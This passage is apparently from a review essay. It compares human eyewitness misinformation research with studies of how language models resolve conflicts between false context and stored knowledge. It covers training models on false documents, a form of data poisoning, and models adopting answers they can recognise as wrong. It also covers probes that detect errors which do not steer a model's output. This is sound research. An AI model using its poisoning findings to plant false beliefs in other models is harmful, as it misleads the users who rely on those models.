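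Reaction times are also evidence that the original memory is still there but harder to reach. Belli and colleagues cite an experiment by Loftus's group in which misled people taking the modified test chose the original item, but more slowly than controls. They suggest that when the false item isn't an option, people keep searching until they find the original. Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, found that a warning just before the test cuts the effect by more than half, which would be hard to explain if most of the original memories were gone.

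### Remembering a detail but not where it came from

Someone who remembers both a Coke and a 7-Up still has to work out which one was in the slides. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, offered a general theory of how people make such judgments and why the judgments go wrong. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also called *Source Monitoring*, make the central claim that a memory usually comes without a label for its origin, so people infer the origin from the memory's features. A memory with a lot of visual detail feels like something they saw, and a memory of the effort of imagining feels like something they imagined. The inference is usually quick, and it fails when two sources produce similar memories. A person who reads about a 7-Up can, pictures it and later recalls the picture may sincerely report having seen the can.

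Belli and colleagues found that some students mistakenly remembered seeing the false item. When students gave it as an answer, they wrote it twice about 9% of the time, which meant they remembered both seeing it and reading about it.

A recent experiment tested the theory with sources that are much harder to tell apart. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, showed 309 people four videos of similar surveillance missions, then gave them a co-witness's faulty account of the first. Some false details were new, while others came from one of the other missions. People resisted the new ones more easily. When a false detail comes from another mission, people have a real visual memory of it, so vividness no longer helps them identify the source.

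A source error doesn't imply that the original memory was damaged. Mike may believe he saw a screwdriver because he has forgotten where he heard about it, whether or not he ever noticed the hammer. By 1989, Loftus no longer considered overwriting the main explanation. Loftus and Hoffman thought that accepting the false detail as one's own memory played a major role and that memory damage played some role. They thought pure guessing played almost none, because misled people chose the false item quickly and confidently.

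Smołka and Rubínová give the current list of causes of the misinformation effect, taken from Blank and Launay: damage to the original memory, a bias toward the suggested answer, source errors, and a misunderstanding of the task. The misunderstanding arises because experimenters present the account as accurate, so participants may not realise that it can differ from the slides.

### A text in the context leaves the weights alone

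A model uses its weights to compute an answer from the whole context, but this doesn't change the weights. If a user deletes the sentence "The capital of Poland is London" and asks again in a new session, the model performs the same calculation that gave Warsaw before. Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the answer can vary, but the deleted sentence has no influence on it. An experimenter can remove text from a model's context, but McCloskey and Zaragoza couldn't make people forget the written account, so they needed a special list of answers.

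Their argument about details that people never stored does apply to language models. The small models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested on book authors, for example, had not stored the correct answers, so the new information could not have erased them.

When the model does know the answer, the text and the stored fact compete during the calculation. A model processes text in layers, each with its own attention heads. With the Poland prompt, some heads copy "London" from the false sentence, and others raise the probability of "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues could therefore shift a small model's answers by rescaling a single head.

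Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model's heads don't divide neatly into fixed "context heads" and "memory heads" that developers could turn up or down as groups. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, who reused Li's test questions, a slight change in the degree of conflict can make a head switch roles. Adjusting one head may therefore push the model toward the text in one prompt and toward its stored knowledge in another. The effects of adjusting several heads also don't simply add up. This probably helps explain why Yu and colleagues had trouble carrying their adjustment over to other tasks.

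Fouilhé and colleagues also converted each layer's output into probabilities for the two capitals and found a clear gap between the probabilities only in the second half of the network. This shows where the winning answer becomes readable, but it doesn't prove that both answers were present in the earlier layers.

Coexistence fits the model case best of the human theories. The original answer survives, and the wording of the prompt helps determine which answer the model gives. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, an instruction to use its own knowledge stopped GPT-5.5 from following most of the false sentences, a change that overwriting can't explain.

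A model may give the false answer because it misunderstands the task, or because it defers to the text and takes the false sentence as a premise. An override rate alone can't distinguish these cases from a failure to retrieve the stored fact. The attention-head studies can't either, because a model that deliberately followed the premise would also need some way to carry "London" from the prompt to its answer.

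Coexistence in a model also only partly resembles coexistence in human memory. People remember both the original detail and the suggested one, whereas a model has stored only the original answer and reads the new one from its context. The human experiments also suggest that misinformation damages some of the original memories, perhaps a sixth to a fifth of those tested, while text in a model's context leaves its stored knowledge unchanged.

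Source monitoring fits less well because the false sentence stays in the context, so a model could in principle check where the detail came from. The model may still fail to separate the context from its stored knowledge. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from a passage, stored knowledge still interfered with their answers.

### Training on false documents does change the weights

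Further training writes new information into the weights, so it could overwrite the original answer. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters on text that included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each altered fact appeared in 1,000 statements. They trained a control copy of each model on the same text with the true capital in place of the false one. The test prompts contained no false statements.

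On direct questions, the original answers seemed to be gone. Tian and Rizoiu gave the models the start of a sentence about a country's capital and compared the probabilities of the true and false endings. The false capital was more probable in 95.8% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

They then checked whether the models would use the false capital in a guessing game that never appeared in training. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best matches the answers, so any change in the picks must come from the model's answers.

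The rule picked the false capital in only 2.7% to 21.3% of games, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than for the control copies. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false capital on 99.6% of direct questions, but its answers in the game still led to the true capital 96.1% of the time.

Some of this gap comes from the scoring. A direct question counts as a failure even if the false capital is only slightly ahead, while the game's rule can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the gap also appears in the individual answers. On single questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth. The direct questions also closely resembled the training sentences, so the models may have learned the sentence better than the fact. Even 1,000 false statements had not erased what the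 models knew about France.

However, the new information did impair the original knowledge. Accuracy in the game fell in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy fell the most, from 88.1% to 61.7%, although it picked the false capital only 10.3 points more often. If a model answers some questions as though the capital were Paris and others as though it were Berlin, its combined answers can match a third city, which would look to a user like an unrelated mistake.

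A model can also pass a direct test after false training has weakened its preference for the true answer. With half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital for 15 of 33 facts. But those 15 facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training turned a correct pick into the false capital. The true capital's average lead on them had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural-log units per token, but the direct test recorded no change because the true capital was still ahead.

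Further training can also cause forgetting unrelated to false content. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B lost 4.39 points on a broad test of 14,042 questions. A copy trained on true capitals lost nearly as much, and the difference of 0.31 points was not significant. Without that control, the decline would have looked like damage from the misinformation.

Tian and Rizoiu later trained models on the correct facts, which restored the models' direct answers but not their decisions. Deleting a false sentence from a prompt, by contrast, removes its whole effect at once. In a trained model, the original and false information share one set of weights, as a witness's memories share one brain, and the model has no text to check for where either came from.

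Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation, from Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires, but the posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, with individual training runs ranging from 2 to 8 of 12. The figure was 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Most of the prompts didn't mention arson, and the models often repeated the story without the inflated number. When the training posts gave the correct figure of 24 but kept the misleading wording about arrests, the models still said that police had arrested people for arson.

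## Does confidence in the original answer protect it?

The more confident a model is in its original answer, the less often it abandons it, but the protection is weak. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, picked 995 questions that a model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Misleading text cut its accuracy on them to 33.8%. People also seem to resist false information better when they remember the original well, though there is little direct evidence for this.

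### Strength and confidence in witnesses

A witness who saw an event clearly should be harder to mislead than one who barely saw it, but this is difficult to test. To measure a memory's strength before presenting misinformation, an experimenter has to ask about it, and that first test typically makes people more susceptible to the misinformation. The alternative is to compare material that people usually remember well with material they usually forget.

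In the second experiment of *How social interactions affect emotional memory accuracy*, a confederate (someone working for the experimenters) gave participants false items. Participants remembered emotional material more accurately than neutral material and accepted fewer false emotional items than false neutral ones, but they still accepted more than half of the emotional ones. The paper also cites an experiment by Brown and Schaefer, in which misinformation affected people's recognition of emotional pictures less than their recognition of neutral ones. Stronger memory may not fully explain these results, because people may also reject a false emotional item when they feel they would have remembered something so striking.

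*Social Conformity in Autism* measured both memory and confidence before participants received any false information. Autistic participants got 67% of the answers right and the comparison group got 69%, with average confidence ratings of 61.7 and 66.3. They then learned what other members of a group had answered. When the group unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants in both samples abandoned a correct answer about two times out of three. They did so significantly less often without the group's influence, so forgetting alone can't explain it.

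This figure is close to an override rate because it starts from correct answers, although some of those were presumably guesses. It is an average, so it doesn't show whether more confident participants switched less. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. On trials with a false group answer, average confidence was 62.3 and 60.9, close to where it started, even though many answers had changed from right to wrong.

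Counting only switched answers can also hide a weaker effect. *Side- and similarity-biases during confidence conformity* describes the usual laboratory test, in which people count as conforming only if they drop their own choice and report the other one. Someone who keeps the right answer but becomes much less sure of it counts as unaffected.

Payne and colleagues found that misinformation did more damage in experiments where controls remembered more, which seems to suggest the opposite. Both could be true if false information can destroy a faint memory but not a vivid one. The damage would then increase as memory went from absent to faint, and decrease as it went from faint to vivid.

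### What confidence means for a model

Researchers who write about the strength of a model's knowledge may be using any of four measures, which don't always agree.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the original answer | Read it from the model's output when no text is present | The model may be sure and wrong |
| Consistency | Ask the question in several wordings and count matching answers | Full agreement can't distinguish fairly sure from nearly certain |
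| Popularity of the fact | Count page views or mentions in training data | A famous subject can have obscure facts |
| How often the fact changes | Count edits in a database | An edit may only correct a mistake |

Researchers measure probability and consistency from the model's own behavior, and use a fact's popularity and edit count to estimate what the model encountered in training.

### The probability of the answer and the size of the falsehood

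In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested the probability measure on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places. They gave six models a document containing the answer, then altered the answer by different amounts. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the true number by factors from 0.1 to 10. For names, they made slight, significant and comical changes, such as turning "Bob Green" into "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

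On questions a model had answered correctly without the document, GPT-3.5 followed a wrong document 62.6% of the time, GPT-4o 60.8%, Llama 3 52.9%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49.0%, Claude Sonnet 40.1% and Claude Opus 31.3%. Only the two OpenAI models' override rates reach the "over 60%" in the paper's abstract. The paper also reports a "context bias" of 15.7% for Claude Opus, half its override rate, apparently because that calculation also counts cases in which the document was right. The standard prompt told models to use the retrieved text, which accounts for some of the overrides.

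For GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Wu and colleagues sorted the questions into ten groups by the probability the model assigned to its original answer, then measured how often it followed the document in each group. In all six subject areas, the models followed the document less often as that probability rose. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a model that was 90% sure followed the document only 4 to 18 percentage points less often than one that was 50% sure. With a prompt allowing reasonable judgment, GPT-4 followed the document less often, and the rate fell more steeply with confidence, than with one requiring strict adherence to the document.

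Models also followed a document less often when its answer was further from the truth. For example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for one use was 30 mg, and GPT-4o originally answered 20 mg. It accepted a document that gave 45 mg, but kept its original answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

A model that rejects an absurd falsehood doesn't always return to its original answer. GPT-4o originally answered that one man was born in Kharkiv. When given a document that changed his real birthplace, Simferopol, to "Simpsonsopolis", it answered Simferopol, apparently because the absurd name was a clue to the real one.

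A high probability is also an unreliable sign that the answer is right. Llama 3 gave its original answers an average probability of 73%, but only 23% of them were right. The figures for GPT-4o were 68% and 47%. GPT-4o was underconfident on Olympic records, where its average probability was 50% but 63% of its answers were right. If confidence makes a model more likely to keep its answer when a text contradicts it, the model will keep many wrong answers that the text could have corrected.

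Still, the probabilities can help in choosing between the two answers. Wu and colleagues ranked the probability of each answer among answers of the same kind, those given with the document or those given without it, and kept the one that ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but it also rejected a correct document in favour of its own wrong answer in 8.5% of cases, up from 2.1%.

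### Consistency across wordings and related facts

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models*, measured consistency by asking each question in seven wordings and grouping the answers that matched. When they asked an older Llama model who sings "Mary Did You Know", it usually said Mark Lowry, but it answered Brandy Clark to one rewording. To calculate a strength score, they multiplied each group's share of the seven answers by the natural logarithm of that share, then added the results. Seven matching answers score 0, a six-to-one split scores −0.41, and seven different answers score −1.95. Their "high" category began at −0.25, so only seven matching answers qualified.

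All six models chose their original answer more often as its strength score rose. GPT-4 kept its original answer on almost half of the Natural Questions, which mostly concern well-known subjects. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier reports that models almost never keep their answer when a coherent text contradicts it. Strength may not explain all of the difference, because Li and colleagues contradicted the model with a short statement, while Xie and colleagues used a full passage. A model can also give the same wrong answer to all seven wordings of a question, so consistency doesn't establish knowledge any better than probability does.

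Xu and colleagues measured a simpler kind of consistency by asking the same question 30 times. A perfect score on this test is compatible with a wide range of confidence. A model that gives an answer with 95% probability (log-odds of 2.9) has about a one-in-five chance of giving it 30 times in a row, while a model at 99.99% (log-odds of 9.2) will almost always do so. This may partly explain why accuracy fell so far on questions that the model seemed to know perfectly. On one of these questions, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it switched to Jacob Palis after reading that several other AI agents agreed on Palis.

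To separate firm knowledge from fragile knowledge, Xu and colleagues also asked about related facts, such as other details of a person's career. They collected about eight related questions for each of 2,000 main questions. Their score multiplies how often the model gets the main question right by the geometric mean of how often it gets each related question right. If a model always answers the main question correctly, but gets one related question right 90% of the time and another 40%, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

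They then took only questions with perfect consistency and compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. A single misleading message from another agent or agents' discussion cost less accuracy in the high-scoring group in all four models:

| Model | Accuracy lost, high score | Accuracy lost, low score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0 points | 25.7 points |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6 points | 28.8 points |
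| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3 points | 22.6 points |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7 points | 28.3 points |

Knowing the surrounding facts therefore helped even when the 30 repeated answers looked equally secure, although it didn't make an answer safe.

### The popularity of the fact

A model has usually read more about popular subjects, so it should know them better. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, introduced two scores to test whether it is also harder to sway on them. The persuasion score measures how much one text changes the model's probabilities for all possible answers:

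persuasion = sum over answers of p(with text) × ln[p(with text) / p(without text)]

Suppose a model gives Warsaw a probability of 90% and London 10%, and a text changes these to 20% and 80%. The text's persuasion score is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. A text that changes nothing scores 0. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of many texts on the same question, so it measures how easily context changes the model's answer probabilities on that subject.

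Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's official language, with 50 real subjects and 50 invented ones for each. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, answers about real subjects were significantly less susceptible to context than answers about invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds with open questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. The gap generally grew with model size, and the smallest model showed none. Answers were also less susceptible when the subject and answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was only −0.23. Context had only a slight effect on answers about very familiar subjects, while its effect on answers about unfamiliar ones ranged from very small to very large.

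The persuasion score counts movement in any direction, which is a drawback for studying false texts. A text that raises the model's confidence in the right answer also gets a positive score. Perhaps partly for this reason, texts that persuaded the model had significantly higher scores than other texts for only 59% of the open questions and 34% of the yes-or-no questions. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) replaces the persuasion score with one that measures movement toward a chosen target answer.

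Later results on newer models also mostly show that context is less likely to override familiar facts. Jeripity Venkata found this mainly after a model had already stated its answer, and Lai and Huang found that models were less likely to adopt false passages about events from before their training cutoff.

### How often the fact changes

Marjanović, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DYNAMICQA*, found that models adopted a document's answer less often when the fact had changed over time, even though they may have read several answers to the same question. The researchers sorted facts by how often people had edited them in Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the answer in a Wikipedia passage with a similar one. Llama 2 switched to the passage's answer in 78% of cases for facts that had not changed and 61% for facts with several edits. The rates were 71% and 52% for Mistral, and 61% and 45%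 for Qwen2.

For Llama 2, the number of edits was also the best predictor of how far a passage moved the model's answers, with a correlation of −0.27. Popularity had a correlation of 0.10, so passages moved the model slightly more on popular subjects. (Jeripity Venkata cites the popularity correlation with the sign reversed.) The variety of the model's answers without a passage, one measure of its uncertainty, had almost no correlation (0.003). Together, the predictors explained only 14% of the variation.

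This would be a problem for retrieval, because facts that change are the ones people most need to update. But Fierro and colleagues, using another 2024 benchmark called MuLan, found that changing facts were easier to update. In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reproduced both results, then applied each study's measure to the other's questions.

The choice of questions affected the results more than the choice of measure. Changing facts were easier to update than fixed ones with MuLan's questions, whichever measure was used, but generally harder with DynamicQA's. For example, when Dey and colleagues applied MuLan's measure to DynamicQA's questions, Llama 2 Chat accepted 27% of updates to supposedly changing facts and 44% of updates to fixed ones.

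The likely cause is how each study decided that a fact changes. MuLan uses kinds of fact that change over time, with one valid answer at any given time. DynamicQA counts edits, and 1,369 of its 2,495 changing facts have an edit count of two. Some of its questions ask who directed a film, which doesn't change after the film comes out. Edits to such a fact are probably corrections or alternative spellings.

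Dey and colleagues also found an error in DynamicQA's code that had understated how often the models answered correctly without a passage. Even after the correction, the three models' accuracy without a passage was only 17% to 23% on unchanging facts and 12% to 18% on changing ones. The switching rates therefore mostly reflect questions the models couldn't answer, and provide little evidence of how often a passage overrides real knowledge.

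MuLan's result is also inconsistent across models. Among three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, only the 4-billion-parameter model updated changing facts more readily than unchanging ones, at 47% versus 38%. For the 1-billion and 12-billion models, the difference was less than one percentage point. Dey and colleagues conclude that it is still an open question whether context reliably updates changing facts.

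Popularity and edit counts aren't interchangeable either. Jeripity Venkata found a correlation of −0.002 between them across 450 subjects. In an analysis of five recent models that included both measures, only popularity predicted resistance. This wasn't a strong test of facts that change, because most of the questions were about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the edit counts covered everything recorded about the subject.

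### A formula for combining confidence with evidence

These studies show that confidence helps protect the original answer, but not how much it should. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis propose a formula that compares the answer a text suggests with the true answer. The margin between them is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the suggested answer's probability to the true answer's, so a negative margin means that the model gives the true answer a higher probability.

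final margin = prior weight × original margin + push from the evidence

This is the log-odds rule from the Warsaw and London example, except that it includes a weight on the prior and the push replaces the log likelihood ratio. An ideal reasoner has a weight of one, and a model with a lower weight discounts its original preference.

For example, suppose a model gives the true answer a probability of 0.90 and a false one 0.01, so the original margin is ln(0.01/0.90) = −4.5. A text then supports the false answer with an illustrative push of 3. If the model gives the original margin a weight of one, the final margin is −4.5 + 3 = −1.5. The model keeps the true answer, and the false one gets about 18% of the probability shared by the two. If another model gives the original margin a weight of 0.4, the final margin is −1.8 + 3 = 1.2, and that model switches to the false answer, whose share is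 about 77%.

Kawada and Kellis measured much larger pushes, from 7 to 36. With a push of 7, the false answer wins at either weight:

| Push | Final margin, weight 1 | False answer's share | Final margin, weight 0.4 | False answer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.5 | 18% | 1.2 | 77% |
| 7 | 2.5 | 92% | 5.2 | 99% |

Higher confidence in the true answer would protect an ideal reasoner. If the true answer starts at a probability of 0.99 and the false one at 0.0001, the original margin is −9.2. After a push of 7 towards the false answer, that answer's share is about 10% for an ideal reasoner, which gives the original margin a weight of one, but 97% for a model that gives it a weight of 0.4. To resist that push, the ideal reasoner must initially favour the truth by about 1,100 to 1, and the model by about 40 million to 1.

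The formula may also explain the shallow slopes in ClashEval. If a model's probability for its own answer rises from 50% to 90% and the false answer's probability stays the same, the margin changes by only 0.59. A weight of 0.4 reduces that to 0.24, which is small compared with the text's push of 7.

### How Kawada and Kellis measured the weight

Kawada and Kellis estimated the prior weight mainly from multi-step arithmetic problems, where they could compute the true answer and propose many wrong ones. They first recorded the probability that a model gave to the true answer and to each wrong one. Then they told the model that a tool or a user had obtained one of the wrong answers, and recorded the probabilities again.

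The weight is the slope of the final margins against the original margins within a problem. Suppose two wrong values start with margins of −2 and −6 and finish at 6.2 and 4.6. The gap between them shrinks from 4 to 1.6, so the weight is 1.6/4 = 0.4. An ideal reasoner would have kept the gap at 4. Because the method compares values proposed for the same problem, differences in difficulty between problems can't produce the slope.

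The weights for the nine models ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, with standard errors below 0.02. In 51 further combinations of models and subjects, including word problems, logic puzzles and physics, the weights ranged from 0.13 to 0.69. The weight also depended on whether the value was attributed to a tool or a user. When Kawada and Kellis analysed the two separately, the weights ranged from 0.00, meaning that the original preference had no influence on the final margin, to 0.85.

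None of these tests used facts about the world, such as the capital of Poland. A model works out the answer to an arithmetic problem but recalls a capital, and it may discount answers it recalls more or less heavily than answers it works out. The measurements of the push also came from problems that each model solved only some of the time. The weight of 0.4 is therefore a reasonable illustration for factual questions, but not a measured value for them.

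The formula is an approximation even in arithmetic, because it assumes that a text makes only the answer it proposes more likely. In practice, the report of a wrong value also made nearby values more likely, and in some models it raised the true answer by as much as 6.3 on the same scale. When the true answer also becomes more likely, the text's net effect in favor of the proposed answer is smaller than the figure for that answer alone.

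### Why a model's own errors persuade it most

The original margin depends on the false answer's probability as well as the true one's, so a likelier error needs less of a push to overtake the truth. Suppose the truth has a probability of 0.90, one wrong answer has 0.09 and another has 0.0001. With a weight of 0.4 on the original margin and a push of 3 from the text, a text that proposes the likelier error raises it to 89% of the combined probability of that error and the truth. A text that proposes the unlikely error with the same push raises it to only 34%.

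An ideal reasoner would also find the likelier error more persuasive, and by a wider gap (67% against 0.2%). Discounting therefore weakens the model's resistance to unlikely errors but doesn't cause the preference for familiar ones.

Kawada and Kellis sampled each model's answers to a problem 48 times and identified its most common wrong answer. They later proposed that value to the model, and also proposed other wrong values about as far from the truth. All nine models accepted their own common error more often than the alternatives. Gemma 4 31B accepted it 65% of the time and the alternatives 6% of the time. Two 70-billion-parameter Llama models accepted theirs 99% of the time, but they also accepted about 65% of the alternatives.

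Many of these cases were not overrides, because the outside report mostly confirmed a mistake the model was about to make. On 77% to 96% of the problems, depending on the model, the common error was already more probable than the truth. But on problems that models always solved unaided, a wrong value close to the truth cut the share of correct answers to 41%. On problems they almost never solved, a similar wrong value raised that share from 0.4% to 15.6%, perhaps because it pointed them to the right region.

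The same reasoning fits ClashEval's finding that models are less likely to adopt a false value the larger the error. Before a model reads any document, a dose of 45 mg is probably more plausible to it than 300 mg, so it needs less evidence from the document to accept 45 mg.

Two sources with the same error rate can therefore do different amounts of damage. Suppose two calculators each give a wrong result for 100 of 1,000 problems. If one makes the mistakes that Gemma 4 31B itself tends to make, the model would adopt about 65 of them. It would adopt about 6 from the other if those errors were similar in size but not ones the model tends to make.

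## Does noticing that a text is wrong keep it from being used?

Witnesses who notice that an account contradicts their own memory tend to resist the false detail. But people also pass over errors that they have the knowledge to catch, and language models do this far more often. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, most models rejected at least 90% of the wrong solutions to logic puzzles when asked to check them. When the same models had to solve the puzzles with those solutions in their context, they adopted 93% to 100% of the ones they had rejected.

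### When readers notice

Many participants in misinformation experiments resist the false detail. Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986), in *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, cite two earlier studies in which about 40% of those who read a false detail later reported it and 60% answered correctly. They propose that people resist a false detail when they notice that it conflicts with their memory of the event, and that noticing depends on how carefully they read.

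In their first experiment, 180 students watched slides of a man stealing a woman's wallet, then read a 15-sentence account on a computer, one sentence at a time. The experimenters told the students a graduate student had written it and asked them for their opinion of the writing. For half of the students, the account included false details, such as a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. These students got 44% of the test questions about those details wrong, compared with 29% for the others. Those who had read more slowly made fewer errors.

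Slow readers may be more careful people, so in later experiments Tousignant and colleagues told some participants to read slowly and others to read quickly. Slow reading made people more likely to notice discrepancies in one experiment and more resistant to false details in another. This is good evidence that slow reading helps people resist false details, but weaker evidence that it does so by helping them notice discrepancies, because the two results come from different people. Slow reading might also help people remember that a detail came from the account.

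Discrepancy detection would explain why the position of a false detail in a sentence matters. In an earlier experiment by Loftus, people were more likely to claim they had seen a nonexistent moustache after being asked whether the intruder "who was tall and had a moustache" had said anything than after being asked what colour the moustache was. The colour question presumably misled fewer people because it drew attention to the false detail.

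Loftus (1979), in *Reactions to Blatantly Contradictory Information*, tested whether people would accept an obviously false detail. Participants saw a thief take a red wallet and later read that it was brown. Almost all of them rejected the brown wallet. They also became more resistant to subtler false details in the same account, apparently because the obvious error made them suspicious of the rest of it.

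In an experiment by Higham and co-workers (2017), misinformation improved people's memory of the event when they noticed that it conflicted with the original. The researchers base their explanation on the idea that people who notice a change also recall what came before it. But part of the benefit could be a selection effect, since people can only notice a discrepancy if they still remember the original.

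### Errors that people know enough to catch

The psychologists Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio studied false statements about general knowledge instead of witnessed events. In one experiment, participants answered factual questions and, two weeks later, read short stories containing errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a final test, they repeated some of the errors even for questions they had originally answered correctly and with the highest confidence. They were no less likely to repeat errors about facts they had known than about facts they hadn't, which also counts against the idea that confidence protects a memory.

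Slower reading didn't help with the stories either. Participants repeated more of the errors when Fazio and Marsh slowed the presentation, and fewer when they had to mark whether each sentence contained an error. Extra time seems to help only readers who use it to check for errors, which people reading fiction usually don't do.

In 2015, Fazio, Marsh and colleagues found that people also neglect what they know when they judge whether a statement is true. Participants rated false statements, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, as truer if they had seen them before. This happened even among people who could name the kilt when asked.

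### Models that reject an answer and then use it

Kawada and Kellis tested whether models have the same difficulty. A model solved each problem unaided, judged whether a proposed answer was right, and solved the problem with that answer in its context, presented as a report from a tool or a user.

Suppose the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and a calculator reports 138. The model can reject that answer from the last digits alone, because 4 × 8 ends in 2, and 2 + 5 is 7. An answer of 137 would pass this check, so the model would have to redo the calculation to find the error.

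The clearest results come from logic puzzles, in which checking is much easier than solving. Each puzzle is a list of conditions of the form "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and a solution sets every letter to true or false so that all the conditions hold. A model can reject a proposed solution by finding one condition that fails. Kawada and Kellis tested 12 models on 2,287 wrong solutions and let them write out their working when they checked. These are five of the results:

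| Model | Wrong solutions rejected when checking | Rejected solutions adopted when solving |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 100% |
| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 93.0% |

The check in the first column used only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100%. Kawada and Kellis also tested the models on individual conditions, with a score that doesn't reward calling everything wrong. Eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 53%, where 50% is chance. Most of the models could check, though often less well than the table suggests.

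The second column isn't an override rate, because the models often had no correct answer to override. Ministral-3B, for instance, solved only 2.6% of the puzzles unaided. When a model can't find another solution, returning the proposed one may be the easiest thing to do.

The paper's abstract describes models as using answers "even after internally verifying their invalidity". That wording is misleading, because the models checked solutions and solved problems in separate trials, so a model that adopted a solution had not just rejected it in the same conversation. The experiment shows that models don't apply a check they can make, much like the people who knew what a kilt was but didn't use that knowledge when they judged the sentence about saris.

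Kawada and Kellis found a similar pattern in physics and molecular biology. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task with usable measurements of checking, the model adopted more than 80% of the wrong answers it had rejected. The range across all 18 was 42% to 99%. In 34 of 42 combinations, the adoption rate for rejected answers differed from the rate for all wrong answers by less than one percentage point, so whether a model could recognise an answer as wrong usually made almost no difference to whether it used it.

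The exception was a DNA task in which the answer is a sequence's matching strand read in reverse. This was the easiest task in the group to check, because a model can go letter by letter, and models adopted fewer of the answers they had rejected. Models that were better at checking also tended to adopt fewer rejected answers. A check therefore seems more likely to affect the answer when it is easy and the model is good at it.

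### How the proposed answer takes over

Kawada and Kellis traced how a proposed number affects Llama-3.1-8B's answer to an arithmetic problem. They ran each problem twice, proposing a different wrong number each time, then copied part of the model's internal state from one run into the other. They copied one layer at a time, either at the position of the proposed number or at the position where the model writes its answer. If the copied state changed the model's preference, that part of the network carried the number's influence.

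In the early layers, the state at the proposed number mattered most. Its influence then faded, and the state at the answer position became more influential about 79% of the way through the network, near layer 25 of 32. In Qwen3-8B, this happened at 81%. These figures are averages, and there was no single layer at which the decision flipped. For Llama, the researchers selected 108 problems on which the choice of number changed the model's behaviour. Copying the state at the answer position flipped the decision on only 19% of them at any layer.

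By that stage the model usually has its own preference. When no number was proposed, Llama had settled whether to rank the true answer above its own most common error by about layer 24 on 82% of problems. When Kawada and Kellis stopped layers 20 to 28 from reading the proposed number, the probability of that number fell almost to its level without the proposal. The original preference was still there, as the coexistence account of human memory would predict.

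Llama was also more likely to accept the number when it looked like an answer to the problem. When the researchers left the number in the same place but attributed it to an unrelated problem, Llama accepted it 33% of the time, down from 86%.

### A verdict that researchers can read but the model doesn't use

A model's internal state can contain information that has no effect on its answer. Kawada and Kellis tested for this by looking for a pattern in the state that distinguished wrong numbers with the right last digit from other wrong numbers. They found one in both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. On new problems, it separated the two groups with a score of 0.84 for Llama and 0.75 for Gemma, compared with about 0.47 for randomly shuffled labels.

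They then strengthened or weakened the pattern to see whether the answers changed. Over the range they tested, Gemma's acceptance of the proposed number rose from 37% to 53%, while a random change of the same size moved it by only 1.5 points. Llama's answers hardly changed, whichever layer the researchers altered. Llama's state therefore represents the warning sign at least as clearly as Gemma's, but only Gemma's answers depend on it. (A wrong last digit is only one clue that a number is false, so the pattern is not a complete verdict.)

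The intervention shows that whatever Llama's internal state registers isn't guiding its answer, even though a reading of 0.84 looks like evidence that the model has detected the error. This matters for anyone trying to find out what a model "really believes" by reading its internal state.

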